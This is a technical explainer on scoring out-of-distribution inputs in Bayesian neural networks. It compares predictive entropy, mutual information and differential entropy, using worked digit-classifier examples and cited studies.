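# Predictive entropy, mutual information and differential entropy as scores for detecting out-of-distribution inputs in Bayesian neural networks

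## Unfamiliar inputs and networks with a distribution over weights

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from the same source as a model's training data. Inputs from that source are called in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). The task matters for neural network classifiers because they return an answer for every input, even an unsuitable one. Some detectors use a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) instead of a single setting, and so gives many predictions for one input. Three scores computed from these predictions are used to detect OOD inputs: predictive entropy, mutual information and differential entropy. The scores do not always rank inputs in the same order because of how the predictions differ from one another.

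### A shoe in front of a digit classifier

Take a network that has learned to sort the handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, and show it a picture of a shoe. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, ran essentially this test, with pictures from the clothing collection FashionMNIST. The network has ten outputs, one per digit, and no output for "none of these". For each digit $c$ it computes a real number $z_c$, the logit, and the softmax function turns the ten logits into probabilities:

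$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k} e^{z_k}}$$

These probabilities sum to one whatever the picture shows, so the shoe receives a probability for each digit from 0 to 9.

The exponential in the softmax amplifies differences between logits, so the shoe may not get ten roughly equal probabilities. If the logit for the digit 2 is 3 and the other nine are 0, the softmax gives the 2 a probability of 0.69. Raising that logit to 6 raises the probability to 0.98. The softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. A picture with a logit of 6 for one digit and 0 for the rest gets the same probabilities as a picture with 1 for that digit and −5 for the rest, even though the lower logits might have indicated that no digit fits well. Raina and Schmah similarly remark that the softmax can collapse informative structure in the logits.

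Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, measured how confident classifiers are on unfamiliar inputs. (The paper also coined the phrase "out-of-distribution detection", according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021).) Their MNIST classifier gave its top digit an average probability of 91% on random noise and 92% on notMNIST, a set of typeface characters. Both averages were higher than the 86% it gave on real digits that it misread. Correctly read digits tended to score higher still, so the top probability can still help detect unfamiliar or misread inputs, even though its value is misleadingly high on them.

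The shoe belongs to a class that was absent from the network's training data, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) calls a semantic shift, as opposed to a covariate shift. In a covariate shift, the label stays valid but the appearance changes, as when a network trained on handwriting is given typewritten characters. *Ramifications of Approximate Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Mitros, Pakrashi and Mac Namee, 2020) gives an example of covariate shift using a classifier for horses, dogs, cats, birds and automobiles. The classifier labels a picture of a dog correctly with nearly 100% confidence up to a rotation of 30 degrees, but labels it a cat at 40 degrees and an automobile at 80 degrees, both with very high confidence. The definition of OOD covers both kinds of shift, even though the handwriting network may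 still classify a typewritten 7 correctly and has no correct label for a shoe.

An OOD score is a function that runs an input through the trained network and returns a single number. By the convention used here, unfamiliar inputs should score high, and the detector flags any input that scores above a threshold. Mitros and colleagues describe the same two steps of scoring and thresholding for Bayesian methods, and they name four common scores: maximum probability, predictive entropy, mutual information and differential entropy. Maximum probability needs its sign reversed to fit the convention.

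Raina and Schmah set the threshold using only in-distribution validation images. This is realistic because whoever deploys a digit classifier does not know what other inputs it will receive. For example, if the threshold is set so that 500 of 10,000 held-out digits score above it, about 5% of future digits will cause false alarms. The share of shoes the detector catches depends on how well the score separates them from digits. Lowering the threshold catches more shoes but also flags more digits.

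### Many sets of weights in place of one

Ordinary training ends with one set of weights. Many other settings would have fitted the digits about as well, and the finished network carries no trace of them. A Bayesian neural network keeps them all, each in proportion to its plausibility. It starts from a prior $p(\theta)$, a probability distribution over the weights $\theta$ before any data come in. A common choice is a Gaussian centred on zero, which corresponds to the ordinary practice of penalising large weights during training, as Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, point out. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the likelihood $p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)$, the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to the labels in the training data $\mathcal{D}$:

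$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(\mathcal{D})}$$

The result is the posterior, the distribution over weights given the training data. To predict the class $y$ of a new input $x$, the Bayesian recipe averages the predictions of all possible networks, each in proportion to its posterior probability. Nobody can carry this out exactly for a network of practical size. The denominator $p(\mathcal{D})$ is an integral with as many dimensions as the network has weights, which means millions for a modest image classifier. Practice therefore substitutes an approximate posterior, draws $M$ sets of weights $\theta^{(1)},\dots,\theta^{(M)}$ from it, and replaces the integral by a plain average:

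$$p(y=c\mid x,\mathcal{D}) = \int p(y=c\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})\,d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p\big(y=c\mid x,\theta^{(m)}\big)$$

Each $\theta^{(m)}$ is a posterior sample, and the average on the right is the predictive distribution. The average is over softmax probabilities, not logits. Computing it requires $M$ passes through the network for each input; Raina and Schmah used $M = 500$.

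Methods differ mainly in where the samples come from. Monte Carlo dropout is the easiest to use. Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen units to zero at each step, and Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, left it switched on after training. Every pass then uses a new random selection of units, which amounts to using a different set of weights. They showed that training with dropout fits an approximate distribution to the posterior of a related model, the deep Gaussian process. Any network already trained with dropout can therefore supply samples without further training.

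Mean-field variational inference changes how the network is trained. Blundell and colleagues give each weight its own Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, independent of the others (hence "mean-field"). Training adjusts the means and spreads to bring the whole distribution as close as possible to the true posterior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This amounts to balancing fit to the labels against closeness to the prior. To draw a sample, one takes a standard normal number $\varepsilon$ for each weight and sets the weight to $\mu + \sigma\varepsilon$. The method doubles the number of parameters to learn.

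SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) approximates the posterior with a Gaussian fitted to the weights that gradient descent visits. In *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) take a trained network and continue gradient descent at a high, constant learning rate, so that the weights keep moving around a good region without settling. They record the mean of these weights and estimate the covariance partly from the variance of each weight and partly from the last few deviations from the running mean. They then sample new weights from the Gaussian with that mean and covariance.

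The Laplace approximation also produces a Gaussian, but it needs no further training. It centres the Gaussian on the trained weights and sets the spread from the curvature of the loss there. The more sharply the loss curves upward as a weight changes, the narrower the Gaussian is in that direction. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) credits MacKay with the first extensive study of the method, in 1992. The full curvature matrix has a row and a column for every weight, so modern versions approximate it or treat only some of the weights as random. *Laplace Redux* (2021) argues that such versions match other approximations while typically using much less computation.

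None of these four samples the exact posterior. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods come closer in principle, since they construct a random walk over weights whose long-run distribution is the posterior. They used to be too slow to be practical for networks. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, report that sampling once took 10 or 100 times as long as the optimisation that precedes it but now takes about as long, and they collect results for networks of 11 to 73 million weights. They concede that nobody can guarantee that such a chain has converged in a large network, so this is also an approximation.

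Deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several ordinary networks trained from different random starting points, are less clearly Bayesian. Sommer and Rügamer note that the members form a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that randomised training does induce some distribution over networks, though without an explicit density. Whether ensembles count as Bayesian hardly matters for scoring, because predictive entropy and mutual information need only $M$ probability vectors for the same input, which an ensemble of $M$ members supplies.

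How varied the samples are depends on where they come from. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, attribute the strong benchmark results of deep ensembles to the fact that separate training runs end in separate regions of good weights, with barriers of poor weights between them. Dropout, SWAG and the usual variational approximations stay near one solution, so their samples tend to be more alike than samples from the true posterior would be.

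### M predictions as M points

A probability vector over the classes is a point in space. With three classes, such as the digits 1, 5 and 7, all possible vectors form a triangle. Each corner assigns all the probability to one digit, and the centre assigns a third to each. For any number of classes, the set of possible vectors is called a simplex. With ten digits it has ten corners and nine dimensions, so it can't be drawn, but the same reasoning applies. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, use the simplex to picture a Bayesian network's predictions for one input. Each posterior sample gives one point, so $M$ samples form a cloud of $M$ points.

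The table gives invented numbers for three inputs and three posterior samples. Each entry lists the probabilities of a 1, a 5 and a 7.

| Input | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 7 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.97 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.99 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 |
| Smudge that could be any of the three | 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
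| Shoe | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

The points for the clear 7 cluster in one corner because every sample assigns high probability to the same digit. The points for the smudge, an ambiguous picture, cluster in the centre because every sample spreads its probability roughly evenly across the digits. The points for the shoe are scattered over the corners because each sample is as confident as it was for the clear 7, but no two samples predict the same digit. The smudge and the shoe have the same average, which is the predictive distribution, so no score computed from that distribution alone can tell them apart, but a score that measures the scatter can.

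Real clouds of sampled predictions are less tidy than these cases. A stroke halfway between a 1 and a 7 puts its points near the middle of one edge of the simplex, and samples can partly disagree while each is also somewhat uncertain. Gal and Ghahramani recorded such clouds for a digit classifier with dropout, rotating an image of a 1 through twelve positions and making 100 passes at each. The network classified the first five images as a 1, the next two as a 5 and the last five as a 7. For the upright digit, the logits of the winning class were well above the others on every pass. In the middle of the rotation, the logits of different classes overlapped, and the softmax output for a single class could take almost any value between 0 and 1. An ordinary single pass would have returned one of those values without showing that another pass might give a different one.

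### Two kinds of uncertainty and a hypothesis

The smudge and the shoe illustrate the standard distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. If a smudge could be a 1, a 5 or a 7, training on a million more digits will not reveal which one the writer meant. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model, and more data of the right kind would reduce it. As the training set grows, the posterior narrows and the networks sampled from it make more similar predictions. On the simplex, predictions clustered tightly away from the corners indicate aleatoric uncertainty, and scattered predictions indicate epistemic uncertainty.

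Gillis and Trappenberg call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either, depending on the class of models and the features available. For example, a digit that is illegible at low resolution may be clear in a sharper scan. Malinin and Gales also distinguish a third kind, distributional uncertainty, which comes from a mismatch between training and test data. The Bayesian framework has no separate category for this mismatch, so it can appear only as epistemic uncertainty, if at all.

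Bayesian OOD detection depends on networks sampled from the posterior disagreeing more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. Suppose the training data are images of digits. Training constrains the weights only through their predictions for digits, so the sampled networks must give similar predictions for the training digits and for new digits that resemble them. The data don't constrain their predictions for an image of a shoe, so those predictions can differ. Gillis and Trappenberg accordingly write that epistemic uncertainty "should be highest" for OOD inputs. Malinin and Gales write that designers of Bayesian methods aim for this pattern through their choice of prior and approximation, but that it is hard to guarantee for large networks.

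The hypothesis is that posterior samples disagree more about OOD inputs than about in-distribution inputs. This is a claim about ranking, so it can fail if the samples disagree about in-distribution digits or agree about OOD shoes. The argument explains why the samples can disagree about a shoe, but not why they must. Li and colleagues deny that uncertainty over the label indicates whether an input is OOD at all. In practice, any test of the hypothesis also tests the approximate posterior that supplied the samples, so a poor result may be due to either.

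## Predictive entropy and mutual information

Predictive entropy and mutual information each reduce the cloud of $M$ points on the simplex to a single number. Both rest on Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly a probability vector spreads over the classes. For a vector $p = (p_1,\dots,p_K)$ over $K$ classes,

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{K} p_c \ln p_c$$

where a class with probability zero contributes nothing. The natural logarithm gives the result in nats. The entropy is 0 if one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, if every class has the same probability. That maximum is 0.693 for two classes and 2.303 for ten digits.

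### Averaging before or after taking the entropy

Write $p^{(m)}$ for the probability vector that posterior sample $m$ gives for an input, and $\bar p$ for the predictive distribution, the average of all $M$ vectors. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the average, $H(\bar p)$. Expected entropy is the average of the entropies:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big(p^{(m)}\big)$$

Expected entropy is high when the individual networks' predictions are uncertain, whether or not their most probable class is the same. Predictive entropy is high in that case too, but it is also high when each network confidently predicts a different class, because averaging their predictions gives a flat distribution.

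Mutual information isolates that second effect. Suppose someone picks one of the $M$ networks at random and then draws a label from its probabilities. The mutual information between label and network measures how much either one reveals about the other. The chance of picking network $m$ and drawing class $c$ is $p_c^{(m)}/M$. If label and network were unrelated, it would be $\bar p_c/M$. Mutual information is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two:

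$$I = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{c=1}^{K} p_c^{(m)} \ln\frac{p_c^{(m)}}{\bar p_c}$$

Now split the logarithm of the ratio into a difference. The terms with $\ln p_c^{(m)}$ add up to minus the expected entropy. In the terms with $\ln \bar p_c$, the sum over $m$ turns $p_c^{(m)}$ into its average $\bar p_c$, which leaves $-\sum_c \bar p_c \ln \bar p_c$, the predictive entropy. Hence

$$H(\bar p) = I + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big(p^{(m)}\big)$$

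so predictive entropy is the sum of mutual information and expected entropy. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, use the same names and compute mutual information by the same subtraction.

The inner sum in the formula for $I$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $\bar p$ to $p^{(m)}$, which measures how far the probability vector $p^{(m)}$ is from $\bar p$. Mutual information is therefore the average divergence of the individual predictions from their mean. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only for identical vectors, so mutual information is zero exactly when all samples give the same prediction.

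The three invented inputs from the digit example, with three classes and three samples, get these values:

| Input | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 7 | 0.112 | 0.107 | 0.005 |
| Smudge that could be any of the three | 1.099 | 1.099 | 0.000 |
| Shoe | 1.099 | 0.112 | 0.987 |

The smudge and the shoe have the same predictive entropy, which is the maximum for three classes. It is nearly all expected entropy for the smudge and nearly all mutual information for the shoe.

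### Two classes and two samples

Two samples and two classes are enough to make the scores rank inputs in opposite orders.

| Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Average | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.637 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.562 | 0.063 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.985, 0.015 | 0.078 | 0.001 |

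In the third row, the average prediction (0.75, 0.25) has entropy 0.562. The two individual predictions have entropies 0.325 and 0.673, with mean 0.499, so the mutual information is 0.562 − 0.499 = 0.063.

The two scores rank that row and the first in opposite orders. Predictive entropy is higher for the undecided pair (0.5, 0.5), at 0.693 against 0.562, but mutual information is lower, at 0 against 0.063. Mutual information ranks the inputs correctly if the undecided pair belongs to an ambiguous digit and the other to a shoe, and predictive entropy does if the inputs are swapped. Which case is more common depends on how ambiguous the in-distribution data are and how the sampled networks behave on unfamiliar inputs, not on the definitions of the scores.

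In the last row, both networks give the same class a high probability. If the input is a shoe, both predictions are wrong, yet both scores are close to zero, so a detector based on either score will accept the shoe as a digit. Mutual information is never larger than predictive entropy, so it must also be low whenever predictive entropy is low. Smith and Gal apply this to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. An attack that raises the probability of a chosen wrong class also lowers the predictive entropy, which limits the mutual information.

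### What a revealed label would teach

Mutual information was a tool for choosing experiments long before anyone used it to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, built on Shannon's work to measure how much information an experiment provides about an unknown parameter. Gureckis Lab's *A Note About Negative Information* (2021) restates the definition as the entropy of the beliefs about the parameter before the experiment minus their entropy afterwards. Because the outcome is unknown in advance, a planner averages this difference over the possible outcomes. A single surprising outcome can leave the experimenter less certain than before, but the average cannot be negative.

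For a classifier, the parameter is the set of weights and the experiment consists of asking for the true label of one input. Raina (2025), in *Logit Disagreement*, writes the result as an expected change in the posterior:

$$I = \sum_{c=1}^{K} \bar p_c \; \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D}, x, y=c)\,\big\|\,p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})\big)$$

By Bayes' rule, observing the label $c$ multiplies the posterior probability of network $m$ by $p_c^{(m)}/\bar p_c$. This shifts posterior probability toward the networks that gave $c$ a higher probability than average.

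For the pair (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), both networks start with weight 0.5. If the label is the first class, the posterior weights are 0.6 and 0.4, a KL divergence of 0.020 from the starting weights. If it is the second class, they are 0.2 and 0.8, a divergence of 0.193. The predictive distribution gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, so the weighted average is 0.063, the same value we got by subtracting the entropies. For the opposed pair (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99), either label moves nearly all the weight to one network. For two predictions of (0.5, 0.5), neither label changes the weights.

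MacKay (1992) brought the idea to active learning, where a learner picks which examples to have labelled. In *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* he derived criteria for gaining information about three different things, and warned that all of them assume a correct hypothesis space. Information gain about the weights was awkward to compute for large models because it requires the entropy of the distribution over weights before and after each possible label of each candidate. With 10,000 candidate images and ten classes, that could require 100,000 updates of the posterior.

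Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, removed most of that work. Because mutual information is symmetric, the expected drop in the entropy of the weights from learning the label equals the expected drop in the entropy of the label from learning the weights, which is predictive entropy minus expected entropy. These entropies are computed from a few class probabilities instead of millions of weights, and the same posterior can be used for every candidate. They applied the formula to Gaussian process classifiers, where the parameter is a function whose entropy is poorly defined.

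The rearranged formula also shows that the criterion is large where the average prediction is uncertain but individual parameter settings give confident predictions. Houlsby and colleagues described these as inputs where the parameters "disagree about the outcome the most". They named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD, and some papers use that name for the score itself. They contrasted it with maximum entropy sampling, which drops the expected entropy and picks inputs by predictive entropy alone. In classification, that method can repeatedly query points near a decision boundary or in regions with noisy labels. An OOD detector that uses predictive entropy can make the same error, since it would wrongly flag ambiguous digits as OOD.

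The two tasks still have different aims, since active learning selects inputs whose labels would teach the model something, while OOD detection identifies inputs from another source. A shoe has no correct digit label, so the label used to calculate its mutual information is only hypothetical, drawn from the network's own predictions.

### The split into aleatoric and epistemic parts

Smith and Gal credit Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis with making the formulas practical for neural networks by inserting the softmax outputs of repeated dropout passes. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, gave the parts their now familiar names. Predictive entropy is the total uncertainty, expected entropy is the aleatoric part, and the remainder, mutual information, is the epistemic part. The reasoning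 is that fixing the weights removes all doubt about the model, so any remaining entropy must come from the data.

Malinin and Gales credit Depeweg and colleagues with interpreting mutual information as total uncertainty minus data uncertainty, whereas *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) credits Houlsby and colleagues with the whole decomposition. The second attribution is defensible because Houlsby and colleagues had already written that their criterion distinguishes uncertainty about the model from uncertainty in the observations.

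Depeweg and colleagues tested the split on regression problems, where the output is a number and the entropies are those of continuous densities. In one problem, the noise varied with the input, and the 750 training points left gaps between three clusters. Mutual information was high in the gaps, but total entropy did not identify them. They then used either the networks' mutual information or their total entropy to choose training data over 150 rounds. On the problem with three clusters, the test log-likelihood (higher is better) was −1.79 with mutual information and −1.92 with total entropy. On a simulated two-dimensional system with more complicated noise, it was 1.18 and 0.57, respectively. The results were about equal on a third problem, where both quantities rose in the same places.

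In the simulated system, the training data were thinnest in the bottom right corner of the state space, but mutual information peaked in the top right corner. The system's behaviour changes abruptly there, so a model needs more data to learn it. For OOD detection, the score should follow the density of the training data, but mutual information by definition measures only the disagreement among the networks that fit those data.

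The identity is arithmetic and holds for any $M$ probability vectors, whether or not its parts measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) states that mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty meaningfully only if the prior and the likelihood are well specified, which repeats MacKay's warning in other terms. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) objects that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than it measures ignorance.

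In practice, noise in the training labels can raise mutual information. Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, trained networks to tell which of six proteins binds to a simulated stretch of DNA, and swapped the labels of half the training sequences for two of the proteins. Under an ideal posterior, every sampled network would split its probability between those two proteins, which would raise expected entropy but not mutual information. Yet mutual information rose for both proteins. Saran and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks had partly fitted the wrong labels, each in a different way.

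### Small disagreements and the variance

When the $M$ predictions lie close together, mutual information is nearly a variance. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, derive this by expanding the entropy of each prediction around the mean prediction $\bar p$. The first-order terms average to zero, because deviations from a mean cancel. The second derivative of the entropy with respect to $p_c$ is $-1/p_c$, so the second-order terms leave

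$$I \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_c)}{\bar p_c}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(p_c)$ is the variance of the probability of class $c$ over the samples. For the pair (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), the variance is 0.0225 for both classes and the formula gives 0.060, close to the exact 0.063. For the opposed pair it gives 0.480 against an exact 0.637, so it is no substitute when the samples disagree strongly.

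Because the variance is divided by the mean probability, the same variance produces more mutual information when the prediction is nearly certain. If two networks put the probability of a class at 0.04 and 0.06, their mutual information is 0.0011, about five times the 0.0002 for probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51. Jain and Bates, who credit the two-class version of the formula to MacKay, find this sensible because more data should be able to remove variation in the model's predictions when the true outcome is nearly certain.

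Jain and Bates also derive how mutual information changes with the size $n$ of the training set. If the model is correctly specified, smooth and identifiable (the data can determine its parameters), the variance shrinks as $1/n$. Doubling the data then roughly halves the mutual information, while the expected entropy settles at the level of label noise. This is the behaviour one would want from measures of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, respectively. They concede that correct specification and identifiability are doubtful assumptions for deep networks.

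Smith and Gal had earlier linked mutual information to variance using a cruder approximation. They replace $\ln p$ by $p-1$, which is accurate only for probabilities near 1, and obtain the sum of the class variances, without the division. For the pair (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) this gives 0.045. They wanted to explain why the variance of the softmax outputs, which several papers had used as an ad hoc score, worked fairly well at detecting adversarial examples. Similar scores are still in use. Saran and colleagues score each input mainly by the standard deviation of a class probability over 100 passes or ten ensemble members. Such a score measures disagreement, as mutual information does, but gives less weight to disagreement about improbable classes, so the two can rank inputs differently.

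### Estimates from a limited number of samples

The formulas are exact for the $M$ vectors at hand, but they only estimate the values that infinitely many posterior samples would give. The estimate of expected entropy is an average over samples, so it is unbiased for any $M$. The estimate of predictive entropy is too low on average, because the mean of the $M$ vectors has random error and entropy is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the error lowers the entropy in expectation. Mutual information is predictive entropy minus expected entropy, so its estimate is too low by the same amount on average.

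The variance formula gives the size of the error when disagreement is small. The average of $M$ independent draws has $1/M$ times the variance of a single draw, and inserting this into the same expansion gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat I_M\big] \approx \Big(1-\frac{1}{M}\Big)\, I$$

for the estimate $\hat I_M$. Two samples miss half of the mutual information on average, five samples a fifth and 100 samples one per cent. With the 500 samples that Raina drew, the bias is negligible.

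Predictive entropy falls by the same number of nats, but the loss matters less because predictive entropy is larger than mutual information. If half the networks in a posterior predict (0.9, 0.1) and half predict (0.6, 0.4), using two random draws lowers the average predictive entropy from 0.562 to 0.531, or about 6%, and the average mutual information from 0.063 to 0.032, or 50%.

A bias that shrinks every score by the same factor does not affect a detector whose threshold is set on scores from the same procedure, because the order of the scores stays the same. Random variation is more harmful because it can change that order. Suppose half of the posterior predicts (0.99, 0.01) and the other half predicts (0.01, 0.99). Two draws come from the same half with probability 1/2, and the estimated mutual information is then 0, the lowest possible score, even though the posterior is evenly split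 between opposite predictions. With ten draws, the probability that all of them come from the same half is about 1 in 500.

Small samples also limit how large mutual information can be. The average $\bar p_c$ includes $p_c^{(m)}/M$ as one of its terms, so the ratio $p_c^{(m)}/\bar p_c$ is at most $M$ and its logarithm is at most $\ln M$. Mutual information is an average of these logarithms, so it has the same limit. It also cannot exceed predictive entropy, whose maximum is $\ln K$. Its upper limit is therefore the smaller of $\ln M$ and $\ln K$. For one of their experiments, Jain and Bates trained four networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With four networks, mutual information is at most 1.39 nats, though the number of classes would allow 6.91.

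When $M=1$, the ceiling on mutual information is $\ln 1 = 0$. A network with a single set of weights gives only one prediction for each input, so there is no disagreement to measure and its mutual information is zero whether or not the input is in-distribution. Malinin and Gales therefore leave the mutual information column blank for the ordinary network in their results.

An ensemble varies only the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, so adding members cannot capture the variation that would come from different training data. Jain and Bates measured this missing variation by training ensembles on randomly reweighted copies of the training set, which imitates drawing new data. They applied the entropy identity twice to split the mutual information into a part due to the reweighting and a part due to the random choices. Over four datasets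 of images and news texts, the part due to reweighting was 0.21 to 0.55 times as large as the part due to random choices. The mutual information of an ordinary ensemble was close to the part due to random choices (0.83 to 0.94 times as large, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.96). Ordinary ensembles thus seem to capture most, but not all, of the disagreement.

The size of the score also depends on the method that supplies the samples. In a small test on MNIST, Jain and Bates compared dropout with a low-compute approximation to retraining on reweighted data. The scores were correlated, but those from the approximation were about a tenth as large, so a threshold chosen for one method would not work for the other.

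### Softmax entropy and maximum probability

Predictive entropy is easy to confuse with softmax entropy, which applies the same formula to the output of a single trained network instead of the average over networks. In the shoe example, each network is confident, with a softmax entropy of 0.112, the same as the predictive entropy of the clear 7. Averaging the outputs of the three networks raises the shoe's entropy to 1.099. Predictive entropy therefore responds to disagreement between networks, although it cannot distinguish this from cases where every network is uncertain. Softmax entropy does not respond to disagreement because it is computed from only one network.

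Expected entropy is the softmax entropy averaged over the posterior samples. It would give the shoe and the clear 7 the same score. Smith and Gal note that earlier work on adversarial examples used expected entropy, mutual information or variance as the score, mostly without examining the choice.

Maximum probability is the largest entry of a probability vector. Like entropy, it can be computed from one network's output or from the predictive distribution. With two classes, negative maximum probability ranks inputs exactly as entropy does, since a larger top probability always means a lower entropy. With three classes the rankings can differ, because entropy depends on how the remaining probability is distributed and maximum probability does not. For example, (0.5, 0.5, 0) has a lower maximum than (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), so it is more uncertain by that score, but its entropy is also lower, at 0.693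 against 0.950. Malinin and Gales class both scores as measures of total uncertainty when they are computed from the predictive distribution.

Published tables do not always mark these differences. In the results of Malinin and Gales, one column headed "entropy" gives the softmax entropy of an ordinary network in one row and the predictive entropy of a dropout network in the next. In the mutual information column, the dropout value measures disagreement between sets of weights, while for the Dirichlet prior network they compute the value from a density over probability vectors that a single network outputs.

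## Differential entropy and the density it is taken of

Shannon entropy applies to a list of outcomes, each with its own probability. A quantity that can take any value in a range has a density instead, and an integral replaces the sum. The differential entropy of a density $f$ is

$$h(f) = -\int f(u)\,\ln f(u)\,du$$

A uniform density on an interval of length $a$ has height $1/a$, so its differential entropy is $\ln a$. For any density with differential entropy $h$, $e^{h}$ is the length, area or volume of a region on which a uniform density would have the same entropy. The score is based on the idea that predictions spread over more of the simplex for an unfamiliar input than for a familiar one. However, calculating differential entropy requires a density, and a Bayesian neural network supplies only $M$ points.

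### Negative values, coordinates and points

Differential entropy can be negative. A uniform density on an interval of length 0.5 has entropy $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.693$, and the entropy decreases without limit as the density narrows, so zero has no special meaning. This is not a problem for a detector, which only compares scores with a threshold.

The dependence on coordinates is more troublesome. Converting lengths from metres to centimetres raises every differential entropy by $\ln 100 = 4.61$, which doesn't change the ranking of inputs. Changing from probabilities to logits can alter the ranking, because it stretches some parts of the scale more than others. With two classes, the difference between the logits is $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and a small step in $p$ becomes a step $1/(p(1-p))$ times as large in $z$. That factor is 4 at $p=0.5$ and 101 at $p=0.99$. A density over $p$ that is uniform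 between 0.495 and 0.505 has the same entropy, $\ln 0.01 = -4.61$, as one that is uniform between 0.985 and 0.995, but when they are expressed as densities over $z$, their entropies are −3.22 and 0.06. Predictive entropy and mutual information do not depend on the choice of coordinates, because their formulas contain class probabilities but no distances or volumes.

A finite set of points has a differential entropy of minus infinity. If we replace each of 500 points on a line with an interval of width $w$ and spread the probability evenly over the intervals, the entropy is $\ln(500w)$, provided the intervals do not overlap. This is −7.6 when $w = 10^{-6}$ and −21.4 when $w = 10^{-12}$, and it falls without limit as the intervals shrink to points. The arrangement of the points makes no difference in the limit, so 500 predictions scattered over all the corners of the simplex have the same differential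 entropy as 500 predictions crowded into one corner. Any finite value for a sampled posterior therefore depends on an assumption about how to fill the gaps between the samples.

### Which density the name refers to

Malinin and Gales meant a density over the simplex for a single input, and the $M$ predictions for that input are draws from it. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) calls such a distribution a "second-order distribution" because it assigns probabilities to probability vectors. The density's differential entropy is high when these vectors spread widely and evenly, and low when they cluster.

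In regression, the network's predictive distribution is already a density over the possible values. The differential entropy of that density corresponds to predictive entropy in classification and has the same limitation, since it mixes noise with disagreement. Suppose all sampled networks predict the same normal density with a standard deviation of 1. The differential entropy is 1.42. If instead half of them predict a normal density with a standard deviation of 0.1 around one value, and the other half predict the same density shifted by 10 units, the differential entropy is only −0.19, although the networks disagree by 100 standard deviations. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions gives the mutual information, which is 0 in the first case and 0.69 in the second.

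The posterior over the weights also has a differential entropy. This entropy is a property of the trained model and does not depend on the input, so it has the same value for a shoe as for every digit and cannot be an OOD score. Mutual information is the expected drop in this entropy on learning the input's label, and it does vary with the input.

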